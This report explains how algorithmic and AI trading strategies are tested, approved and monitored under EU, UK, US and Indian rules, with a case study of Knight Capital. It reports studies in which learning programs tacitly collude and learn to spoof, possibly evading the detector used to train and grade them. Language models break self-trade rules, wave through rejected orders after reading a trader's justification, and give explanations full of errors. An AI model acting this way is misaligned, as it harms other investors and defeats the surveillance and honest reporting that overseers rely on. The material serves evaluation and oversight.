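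Critics have reasons to doubt that this would happen in a real market. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements almost to zero, which makes a rival's trades very easy to detect. That objection does not apply to the mechanism that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets, but their programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. At one period per second, that would take from three to more than 8,000 years of US trading days. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then trade against rivals trained differently. Dou and colleagues gave all their programs the same algorithm and settings, and say that this similarity helps collusion, though it is not strictly necessary.

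Others argue that apparent collusion comes from programs that haven't explored enough alternatives. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) cites earlier work that reached this conclusion and argued that regulators need to worry only about unsophisticated algorithms. The "artificial stupidity" result fits that explanation, but the punishment result fits it less well, because Koulouris and Campajola checked that their programs had tried selling both faster and slower than the competitive rate. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed records coordination between firms in a live market, so the evidence for learned collusion still comes only from simulations.

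### Whether a breach requires intent

Byrd notes that US futures law defines spoofing partly by the trader's intent to cancel the order. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces that law, has stated that merely reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd concludes that a program that learned to spoof by accident might not violate current law. Its operator would still be taking a considerable risk. The CFTC brought and settled 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for $920 million, and an operator who saw the alerts and left the program running could hardly claim that the spoofing was accidental.

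Many other rules don't depend on intent. A position above the limit is a breach whatever the program's purpose, and FINRA's requirement on self-trades applies specifically to unintentional ones. Brokers must also supervise their algorithms, so a broker can be at fault for poor supervision even if nobody meant to mislead the market.

Collusion is a harder case because, as Dou and colleagues note, antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their programs had neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, therefore rejects the word "collusion", asking "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" This is a strong point about current law, and it makes learned collusion of this kind closer to a regulatory risk than to a compliance risk. The economic concern remains, because other investors would get worse prices whether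 or not the programs had agreed on anything.

### Bringing the rules into testing

Evaluators can add rules to a simulation by removing actions from the program's options. Byrd's restricted program could not place or cancel a bid. A gate, the kind of pre-trade control that Nandi and colleagues tested, instead lets the program submit any order and rejects those that break a rule. The gate needs to operate during training and backtesting as well as in live trading. Otherwise the program may come to rely on trades that the live system will block, and the backtest will include their profits.

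Another method puts a penalty in the reward. Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by one minus the spoofing score:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ is the detector's score for the last 20 order actions. A sale that the detector considers 75% likely to be part of spoofing therefore earns only a quarter of its normal reward.

Evaluators can also replay simulated orders through the surveillance software a firm uses on its real trades. This requires the simulator to record every order and cancellation with its time, but many backtests save only completed trades. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some firms considered conduct risks more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than during testing. By then the orders have reached the market, and the firm has already counted profits from such orders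 in deciding to deploy the strategy.

Surveillance software makes mistakes too. Luo and colleagues asked four language models to identify five kinds of abuse, including wash trades, spoofing and marking the close, in 900 artificial trading records. The models' F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 61 to 71 out of 100. A simple statistical classifier trained on similar records scored 89, though it would probably do worse on real abuse that looked different from its training data. The language models scored 8 to 18 points higher when account names revealed each trader's role, so a test with such names overstates how well they would work.

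Compliance staff can catch problems that software misses, such as a strategy whose profit has no lawful explanation. The FCA found that compliance staff in some firms questioned developers closely before deployment, while those in others lacked the technical knowledge to do so. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model Claude Fable reviewed 128 orders that the simulator had rejected and wrongly approved 8 of them. When it could also read the trader's explanation, it approved 19, and when told to check each rule explicitly, it approved 2. The effect was unclear for the other three models, and people may respond differently, but judging the orders before reading the explanation takes reviewers little effort.

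### A ban or a penalty

In Byrd's results, the program with a penalty earned about $20,000 a day, while the restricted program earned $405 and the honest rule earned $517. The ban therefore cost little compared with lawful trading, and the penalised program's larger profit favours the penalty only if it was earned lawfully. The ten order-book traders lost about 50 times as much against that program as against the honest rule. It may have found a lawful way to profit from them, or a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. Its low spoofing score can't settle this, because Byrd used the same detector to train the program and to grade it.

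A penalty also doesn't prevent a breach when the profit outweighs the penalty. The unrestricted program earned $61,764 with an average score of 0.755, so the formula would have reduced its reward to roughly $15,000, still about 29 times what the honest rule earned. For spoofing to earn less than honest trading in that market, the detector's score would have had to be about 0.99 each time.

Bans can also reduce legitimate trading, depending on how broad they are. The gates that Nandi and colleagues tested stopped all of Sonnet's self-trades but reduced the amount it both bought and sold by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the gates rejected, only 16 were attempted self-trades, while 63 broke a separate limit on the number of price levels at which the model could quote. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut the sessions with self-trades from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no clear loss of trading.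 For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway, the reminder reduced trading with no detectable benefit.

A ban suits rules that a computer can check when an order arrives, such as position limits, short-sale prices, self-trades and lists of stocks in which the firm holds inside information. Spoofing cannot be detected from a single order, and a ban on cancelling would stop honest market makers from updating their quotes. Spoofing and marking the close therefore need a penalty larger than any profit from a breach, followed by a check with a detector not used in training. The separate detector is needed because the strategy may have learned to evade the one it was trained with, just as it may have overfitted the historical data, which is why investors want out-of-sample returns.

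## What regulators require before an algorithm goes live

A firm can break the law by skipping the tests, approvals and monitoring that regulators require, even if every order its strategy sends is lawful. Regulators can also change these requirements while the strategy is trading. Premise 5, that every trade is permitted now and later, therefore depends on the firm's conduct and on future rules as well as on the orders.

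The EU's rules are among the most detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out what investment firms must do to meet a general duty in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA publishes the current UK text.

RTS 6 exists to keep markets orderly, so none of its tests measures profit. A strategy that loses money every day can pass them all, provided it doesn't malfunction, break rules or disturb other traders. A clean RTS 6 record supports premise 5 and premise 6 (the live system does what the tested one did), but provides hardly any evidence for the first four.

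### Which algorithms the EU rules cover

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer automatically sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, interprets this definition broadly. According to its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is trading algorithmically if a program chooses the quantity, even if a person approves each order. Software that only suggests a trade falls outside the definition if a person then places the order by hand.

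The testing rules apply if an investment firm lets a language model send its own orders, but not if the model recommends a share and a trader types in the order. MiFID II covers bitcoin futures but not ordinary purchases of bitcoin.

RTS 6 applies to firms, not private customers. Some brokers offer direct electronic access, which lets customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker must then run its own checks on those orders and is responsible for the customer's compliance.

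### From first test to yearly review

1. Method and approval. Before deploying an algorithm or substantially updating it, the firm must settle how it will develop and test it. The tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, follows the exchange's rules, does not add to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment.
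2. Conformance testing. The firm checks that its program works correctly with the exchange's matching system and data feed. For example, if the exchange reports that 200 of 1,000 shares have traded, the program must record 200 and know that 800 are still on order. The firm repeats the test when the exchange materially changes its system.
3. Simulation testing. The firm runs the algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in. It may use an exchange's or a vendor's test environment but remains responsible for the tests. Unlike a backtest, this test looks for bad behavior, so useful cases include a frozen price feed, an empty order book and a sudden 10% fall.
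4. Controlled deployment. The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges. The European Commission wanted these limits to be cautious, and to apply even to an algorithm that has already worked well on another exchange. *From simulation to real money in stages* describes how firms raise them.
5. Monitoring. While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch it in real time. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, a power called kill functionality, and must know which algorithm sent each order. A separate surveillance system looks for market abuse.
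6. Yearly self-assessment. The risk management team reviews the algorithms, the approval process and the emergency plans, and writes a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix the faults it identifies. ESMA expects a verdict on each relevant article of RTS 6, with reasons.

The yearly review includes stress tests at twice the firm's peak volume. If the busiest period in the last six months brought 3 million messages (new orders, changes and cancellations), the firm must show its systems can handle 6 million. It must also test at twice its peak trading volume, which ESMA accepts is harder to simulate. These tests don't measure losses, so a strategy that would lose half its money in a crash can pass. They are also easy to pass for a firm that has only just started trading, because its past peak is low.

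Kill functionality cancels outstanding orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. If a faulty program has already bought $10 million of shares, the firm still owns them. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for managing open positions when a system is down.

### Retraining and bought-in models

A firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new decision rules, new markets, different risk limits, a new data supplier, or retraining a machine-learning component.

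Many strategies retrain their models on a schedule, some every week. Each new model can trade differently from the last even if the code hasn't changed, so the firm can't rely on its approval of an earlier version.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when an update changes the size of its positions by more than 10%. If each weekly update increases positions by 3%, none triggers a retest, but after ten weeks the positions are 34% larger. The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested instead of with last week's.

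An investment firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it under RTS 6 and must understand it well enough to oversee it. ESMA also expects contracts for outsourced algorithms to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

These conditions are hard to meet with a commercial language model. The supplier usually keeps the training data private and may replace the model with a new version. An investment firm that switched versions in live trading, as Yu and colleagues did with DeepSeek in a backtest, would need to test the algorithm again because the part that makes the decisions would have changed.

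### Hard blocks, soft blocks and split orders

RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control, which are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches the market. Price collars reject orders too far from a reference price. Three limits cap the value of an order, its number of shares, and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on.

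A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it. ESMA (2026) does not count a limit as a hard block if the trading desk can lift it or a trader can get around it by splitting the order. In exceptional cases, a firm may still send a blocked order once the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may still go ahead. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them.

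ESMA's guidance on these controls followed a flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. That day, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader had been able to dismiss the warnings and that the bank had no hard block to reject the whole basket.

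A soft block depends on a person reading the warning. In a fully automated strategy, the program could resubmit the order, so the warning has to go to someone who is watching.

Firms must apply limits to the whole order (the parent order) as well as to the pieces it is split into (the child orders). The fund in the earlier example wanted 20,000 shares at about $50 and might buy them in 100 pieces of 200 shares, worth $10,000 each. Every piece would pass a limit of $50,000 per piece. If a fault means the program fails to record its fills and keeps buying, 1,000 pieces would also pass, and the fund would end up with $10 million of shares instead of $1 million. A check on the running total would stop the buying at 20,000 shares. If the model mistakenly generates an order for 2 million shares at the start, a limit on the parent order would block it before any trade.

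These limits affect a strategy's returns as well as its safety. A price collar is most likely to reject orders in a crash, when a strategy may be trying to sell. A backtest without the collar would record those sales as completed and understate the loss.

ESMA wants firms to set the limits using quantitative data, record how often each is triggered, and consider whether AI produces the trading signals. ESMA names reinforcement learning and generative AI among the technologies whose signals often reach the market without human intervention.

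### What the FCA found at ten firms

In August 2025, the FCA reported on ten firms that trade with their own money, using their latest self-assessments, data requests and meetings. It found that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. ESMA's 2024 review of firms across the EU found that practices differed widely and were not always robust. The FCA's findings were probably more favorable partly because it looked only at specialist trading firms.

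Simulation testing varied more between firms than the controls did. Better firms tested on stressful periods of market history and added new ones as they occurred. Others used a narrow range of scenarios or had no written testing policy. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithms.

Firms generally deployed algorithms slowly and monitored them closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in another market. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked past changes for material ones that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Weaker firms had not documented what counted as a material change, or did not inform the board about deployments. Some firms left whole subjects, such as outsourced technology, out of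 their self-assessments.

The FCA gives no counts for most of these findings, and it did not compare the firms' practices with their trading errors or losses. The review therefore shows how widely compliance varies, but not how much harm the better practices prevent.

### Brokers and banks in the United States

The US has no single counterpart to RTS 6. The main US safeguard, the market access rule, applies to brokers. Before the SEC adopted it in 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks in between. The rule requires brokers to control their own filters, which must reject duplicate orders, orders that exceed credit or capital limits, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that don't meet pre-trade regulatory requirements. The broker must review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify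 it. The SEC's first case under the rule concerned the trading firm Knight Capital, whose 2012 failure the next section describes.

A hedge fund that is not a broker can run a strategy it has barely tested, as long as the orders pass its broker's filters. These filters protect the exchange and the broker from very large errors but do little for the fund's investors.

FINRA's 2015 notice recommends that the brokers it oversees test algorithms away from live systems, track changes to code, have a quick way to disable an algorithm, and keep a plain description of each strategy so that supervisors don't have to start with the code. These are suggestions for meeting a binding duty to supervise. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing a stock-trading algorithm, and those who direct them, to pass an exam and register. If a language model writes the strategy, the person directing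 the work would presumably have to register.

Large banks have separate guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers any complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes checking the model's design and data, comparing its output with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. Testing during development may include out-of-sample data and data from a later period.

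SR 26-2 comes much closer than RTS 6 to addressing whether the forecasts are any good, which is what an investor would want to know. A bank that followed it closely would check for look-ahead bias and overfitting. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

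A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope because the technology is new and changing fast, but other machine-learning models are still covered. A boosted-tree model that forecasts returns is therefore covered and a language model that does the same job is not, even though only the language model may have memorised the test period. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning is covered, because the footnote doesn't define "agentic" and a program that chooses its own trades might count as agentic.

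Banks still have to govern the systems excluded from the guidance through their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve the problems of agentic AI by themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks and issued the guidance jointly with other agencies, says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use such systems.

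### Showing simulated results to clients

Regulators also restrict how firms present backtests to customers. The US warning for trading advisers, quoted at the start, covers futures. The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers treats backtests as hypothetical performance. An adviser who advertises backtests must have policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience, and must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations.

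In 2023, the adviser Titan Global Capital Management paid more than $1 million to settle SEC charges under this rule and others. It had advertised an annualised return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy without making clear that it had extrapolated the strategy's first three weeks of performance to a full year. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, compounded for a year, produces that return.

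In the EU, firms may show clients simulated past performance only for a financial instrument or index. They must base the simulation on the real performance of the same or closely related instruments, and warn prominently that it is not a reliable guide to future results.

None of these rules expressly requires a firm to disclose how many strategies it tested. A firm could test 1,000 worthless strategies on one year of data, advertise the best with a Sharpe ratio above 3, and attach every required warning. An investor would have to ask how many it had tested.

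### India's rules for retail algorithms

In many countries, private investors can now connect a trading program to their broker with little formality. India's securities regulator, SEBI, introduced rules for this kind of trading in a February 2025 circular and phased them in, with all brokers due to comply by April 2026. Anyone who sells algorithms to retail customers must register with the exchanges and operate through a broker, who is responsible for the algorithms. Every automated order carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange can shut down a single algorithm for all its users.

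If users can see an algorithm's logic and reproduce it, the exchange registers it as a "white box". Otherwise it is a "black box", and the seller must also register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the seller must register the algorithm again. Most machine-learning strategies would be black boxes, and it is unclear from the wording whether retraining counts as a change in logic.

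In India, investors who write their own programs need to register them only if the programs place more than ten orders per second, the threshold the exchanges set. A language model that trades every few minutes would be far below it. India also restricts performance claims more tightly than the US or the EU does. Since 2022, its securities regulator, SEBI, has barred brokers that offer algorithmic trading from referring to an algorithm's past or expected returns.

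India's system lets the exchange trace and stop a bad algorithm, but like RTS 6, it does not establish that the algorithm makes money. A retail buyer could easily mistake registration for an endorsement.

### Estimating the risk that rules change

Evaluators have decades of daily data on price risk, but major rule changes are rare and each one is different, so they have to use scenarios for those. The simplest method is to rerun the backtest with a possible new rule in force and everything else the same.

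Suppose a strategy earns 12% a year with a beta near zero, but only 5% with a beta of 0.6 when it can't sell short. A short-sale ban would then cut its return by seven points and expose it to losses when the market falls. A firm can also test the effect of a rule requiring a three-month wait before using a retrained model, by delaying each new model in the simulation.

A rule that ends the strategy requires a different calculation. If the chance of such a rule at the end of each year is $p$, the strategy trades for an average of $1/p$ years. If $p$ is 20%, a strategy that costs $2 million to build and earns $1 million a year is worth trying, because it trades for five years on average. If $p$ is 50%, it trades for two years on average, and the firm only breaks even. The firm has to guess $p$, but it can use this calculation to see how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision.

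The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including a formal assessment before they go on the market. AI used for algorithmic trading was not on the high-risk list when ESMA published its briefing, but the list is reviewed every year. If trading were added, a firm might have to complete the assessment before deploying a strategy that it can now approve internally. Systems that interact directly with people may already have to meet the act's transparency rules.

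US banking rules could tighten or loosen. In September 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. The OCC (2026) has also issued a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers market activities and adds to ordinary model-risk management, so examiners can still scrutinize a trading agent that falls outside SR 26-2.

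*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who describe growing efforts by banking regulators to contain AI risks. In the UK, the FCA commissioned the Mills Review. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, interprets the review as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

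Regulators don't always adopt the rules they propose. In 2015, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed requiring automated traders to test their systems and give it access to their source code. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

### Do the rules suit systems that learn?

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and there is a good case that they don't need to. Most of the controls apply to orders, whatever produced them. A price collar rejects a bad order whether it came from a neural network or a hand-written rule, and the firm can cancel either kind. The duty to retest after material changes already covers retraining, and supervisors can use the yearly report to ask about AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly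 argues that bank examiners already have some of the tools they need.

The testing rules fit less well when a program keeps learning while it trades. They rely on an algorithm behaving the same way tomorrow as it did when tested today, and a program that keeps learning has no fixed version to approve. A firm can solve this by freezing the model between approved updates, but the strategy then adapts more slowly, and its backtest must include the delay.

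Language models can act differently on identical inputs, so one successful test proves little. In the order-book experiments described earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions, or 1.25%. At that rate, a firm that ran 30 test sessions would have about a 69% chance of seeing no self-trades. It would need about 240 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. RTS 6 sets no minimum number of test runs.

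Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of what the algorithm does, and ESMA infers that the algorithm should be explainable. Language models readily explain their trades, but most of the explanations they gave in the Shanghai stock arena contained mistakes or unconfirmed claims. Such explanations would be unreliable evidence that a firm understands its algorithm.

Some harms come from the interaction of several firms' programs. Two programs that learn to trade cautiously against each other, as in the collusion simulations, could each stay within every price, size and message limit. Each firm's self-assessment would be accurate but would not reveal the problem. Only an exchange or regulator that sees both firms' orders could look for it.

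The disagreement is about how much a firm can rely on limits when it can't predict an algorithm's behavior. Limits work well against a single large error, such as an order 100 times too big, but poorly against a long series of small, individually acceptable orders that together mislead other traders or slowly lose money. A firm can reduce this weakness by also limiting cumulative losses and total positions. RTS 6 already requires market and credit risk limits, but it lets the firm choose the numbers.

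## From simulation to real money in stages

A firm should choose its limits before it knows how a strategy will perform, because afterwards it will want to keep trading. Practitioners therefore move a strategy from simulation to real money in stages, each with a test that the strategy can fail. The sequence below combines ordinary statistical precautions with steps that FINRA and the FCA describe, but no regulator prescribes all of it. The first four stages mostly recheck premises 1 to 4, and the last four test premise 6, that the live system does what the tested one did.

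| Stage | What the firm checks | The strategy passes if | It stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hypothesis and limits | The reason for the profit, the largest acceptable loss | Both are on paper before the first backtest | The reason changes to fit the results |
| Final untouched data | Results on a period nobody has used | They reach a level set in advance | They fall short, or someone has already looked |
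| Stress rerun | Doubled costs, delayed fills | It still makes money | A small change removes the profit |
| Independent review | Code, data, record of trials | A second person gets the same result | A difference remains unexplained |
| Paper trading | The running system | Records match for several weeks | Orders repeat, or holdings are wrong |
| Pilot trades | Real fills at small size | Costs match the backtest | Costs exceed the expected profit |
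| Gradual increase | Costs at larger size | Costs rise as forecast | Costs rise faster |
| Monitoring | Inputs, holdings, losses | All stay within limits | A limit is crossed |

### Checks before the first order

A useful hypothesis makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that shares recover after a sudden fall because hurried sellers accept low prices. The recovery should then be stronger after unusually heavy selling and weaker when bad news caused the fall. If the backtest shows the same profit in both cases, the explanation is wrong, and the profit may be luck.

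Some teams set numerical pass criteria. A template in rustybt's *production deployment*, a guide to an open-source trading library, requires a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 on data from 2020 to 2023, a maximum drawdown below 20%, and an average Sharpe ratio of at least 0.8 across ten walk-forward tests. Over four years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would miss the first threshold half the time, and one with a true ratio of 0 would reach it about 2% of the time.

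A test on the final untouched data can't settle whether a strategy works either. With two years of data and a required Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about 76% of strategies with a true ratio of 1 would pass, but so would 24% of worthless ones. The test still removes about three quarters of the worthless strategies, as long as nobody reuses the data after a failure.

The stress rerun shows how much room for error a strategy has. With a $25 million portfolio, the strategy in the liquidity section earned 15% a year before costs and 6.6% after them. Doubling its costs from 8.4% to 16.8% produces a loss, so it would fail the test at that size. Singha and colleagues report that their gold strategy stayed profitable with up to twice the assumed costs and with fills one or two days late. Their basic charge for the spread and fees was only 0.7 basis points per round trip, so doubling it is a mild test. A strategy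 that fails when fills are delayed may still be sound but depend on speed, in which case the firm has to show that it can trade that fast.

FINRA suggests that someone other than the developers test the software. A reviewer can also catch inconsistent figures. Singha and colleagues report a 43% yearly return at 15% volatility, with a maximum drawdown of 0.52% in more than ten years. An account with that volatility typically moves by about 0.9% in a day, so the volatility and drawdown can't be for the same account. The drawdown was probably calculated at the strategy's actual position size, which averaged 3.3% of the fund.

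Running the strategy in a second backtesting program is another good check, because the first may contain errors. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* documents defects in three widely used programs, Zipline-Reloaded, NautilusTrader and Backtrader. Results can also differ without a defect. Nearly all pairs of programs in the study differed by at least 0.18%, because some recorded the starting value before paying for the first purchases and others afterwards. A reviewer who knows this can discount that difference and investigate any others.

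### Pilot trades and gradual scaling

After paper trading exposes the obvious faults, the firm sends a few small real orders. FCA reviewers found that trading firms examined such pilot trades closely, and that some firms documented each stage of deployment and had senior staff approve it. FINRA recommends limiting the size of the pilot and expanding it only as results confirm that the algorithm works.

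The firm can use the pilot to forecast costs at the next size. Under the square-root law, orders that cost 6.7 basis points in impact at 0.25% of daily volume should cost about 13.3 at 1%. If the orders at 1% cost 20 instead, the strategy's capacity is less than half the estimate.

If ordinary price moves make the cost of a single order vary by 30 basis points, it takes about 80 independent orders to detect that difference at two standard errors. At 20 orders a day that takes four days, or longer if the costs of a day's orders all rise and fall with the market. A firm that measures costs this way can increase its trading size every few weeks. These checks confirm its costs and that its systems work, but not that the strategy is profitable.

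### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means rerunning the backtest over the period in which the strategy traded live, then explaining any difference between the two results. QuantConnect's *Live Trading* explains that the platform, which is used to write and run trading algorithms, automatically runs a backtest alongside every live strategy and plots both account values. The two lines overlap exactly if the results match. The rerun should start at the same time and with the same amount of money as the live strategy, and QuantConnect's *Meta Analysis* also recommends plotting the individual fills from both on one chart.

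The total difference between the backtest and live results is not very informative until the firm splits it into causes. One method is to start from the backtest and replace its parts, one at a time, with what really happened. The table shows an invented month in which the backtest gained 2% and the live account gained 0.9%.

| Version | Return | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on the usual historical data | 2.00% | | |
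| With the data the live system received | 1.85% | −0.15 | Data |
| With the forecasts the live model made | 1.60% | −0.25 | Signal |
| With orders at the times the system sent them | 1.45% | −0.15 | Timing |
| With the prices and fees of the real fills | 1.15% | −0.30 | Price |
| With the quantities that really filled | 0.90% | −0.25 | Size |

Live and backtest results can differ for several reasons, each with its own remedy. If the data differ, the vendor may have corrected a price after the live system used it. If the data match but the signals differ, the server may be running an old version of the model. The platform itself can also cause timing differences. According to QuantConnect's *Live Reconciliation*, its backtests choose the list of eligible stocks at midnight by default, while live strategies choose it about six hours later, so the lists may differ. A program that restarts without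 its saved records can also make different decisions from one that ran without interruption.

The five differences can cancel one another out. If stale data added one point and poor fills subtracted one, the two account values would match and both faults would continue. A firm therefore needs a limit for each cause as well as for the total. How the total divides among the causes also depends partly on the order of the steps. In *QuantCortex*, for example, shifting a strategy's trades to an earlier close changes the returns it earns and also moves the fee for the first purchase out of the test period, so the "timing" difference includes a little cost.

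*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) reconstructed the trades of a system of LLM agents on 119 dates between March and August 2026. Over the dates that overlapped, the reconstruction returned 25.8 percentage points more than the system's account. Part of the gap came from differences in position size, caused by unfilled orders and leftover holdings. The reconstruction also had a timing error, because it filled orders at the market's opening price even though some of the agents' inputs came from later in the day. Rerunning it with every decision delayed to the next session removed the error but also made the signals a day older, so the rerun could not isolate the error's effect.

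Execution alone may explain little of such a gap. In the cryptocurrency experiments of Yu and colleagues, delays, price differences and deviations from the intended order size all had little correlation with the gap between backtest and paper-trading returns. A firm that reconciles only its fills would miss any part of the gap that came from the data or the signal.

Yang and colleagues tracked three simpler figures while paper trading with FinRL-X: the share of orders the broker rejected, how often a safety limit was triggered, and the gap between intended and actual portfolio weights. All three stayed low. A firm can check these figures every day, between full reconciliations.

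### Detecting drift

A live system can match its backtest perfectly and still lose money because the market has changed. Analysts use the term drift for a change in a model's inputs or in the relationship between those inputs and returns.

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index. The analyst divides the training values of an input into bands and compares the share of values in each band with the share in live trading:

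$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (l_i - t_i)\,\ln\frac{l_i}{t_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the training share of band $i$ and $l_i$ the live share. Suppose each of five bands held 20% of the training values, and live trading puts 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in them. The index is about 0.14. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

Input drift can be harmless, for example when all stocks become more volatile and the model handles that well. A more dangerous case is when the inputs look normal but no longer predict returns, which can happen when other investors discover the same signal. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal this, and that is slow because a 20-day forecast can't be scored until 20 days have passed.

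### Stop rules and bad luck

The simplest protection against both kinds of drift is a rule that stops trading after a set loss. Such a rule will sometimes stop a good strategy. For a strategy with yearly return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, the average time until the account first falls by $D$ from its peak is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\left(e^{z} - 1 - z\right), \qquad z = \frac{2\mu D}{\sigma^2}.$$

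If $\mu$ is zero, the average is $D^2/\sigma^2$. The table applies this to three strategies with 10% volatility.

| Fall that triggers the stop | True Sharpe ratio 1 | True Sharpe ratio 0 | True Sharpe ratio −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years | 1.5 years |

A 5% limit stops all three strategies within months, so it hardly distinguishes between them. A 20% limit rarely stops the good one, but lets the worthless one run for four years on average. Real results are worse, because markets have more extreme days than the formula assumes.

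A sensible compromise is to treat losses and malfunctions differently. After a 10% loss, the firm might halve the position and start a review, since it can't yet tell bad luck from a failed strategy. A program that holds shares the firm never ordered has malfunctioned and should stop at once, even if it is making money. Limits on malfunctions can be very tight because a working system should almost never reach them. The firm should also include every stop rule in the backtest, since a rule that sells after a fall misses any recovery.

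### Knight Capital: a fault in deployment

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a 45-minute fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped this function once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function.

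In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote new router code that was meant to delete an old function, and they reused the marker that had once activated that function. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The program opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker activated the old function, which sent orders without stopping. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. Many of the orders were short sales of shares that Knight had not arranged to borrow, which was also a compliance breach.

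Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight had automatic loss limits only for certain strategies of one trading group. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

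The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the failure. In the sequence above, that check is part of independent review, which should cover the installed system as well as the code. Pilot trades would have helped only if they had reached the eighth server. If each pilot order went to one of the eight servers at random, there would have been about a 74% chance that at least one of ten orders reached it, so a firm should send at least one order through every server.

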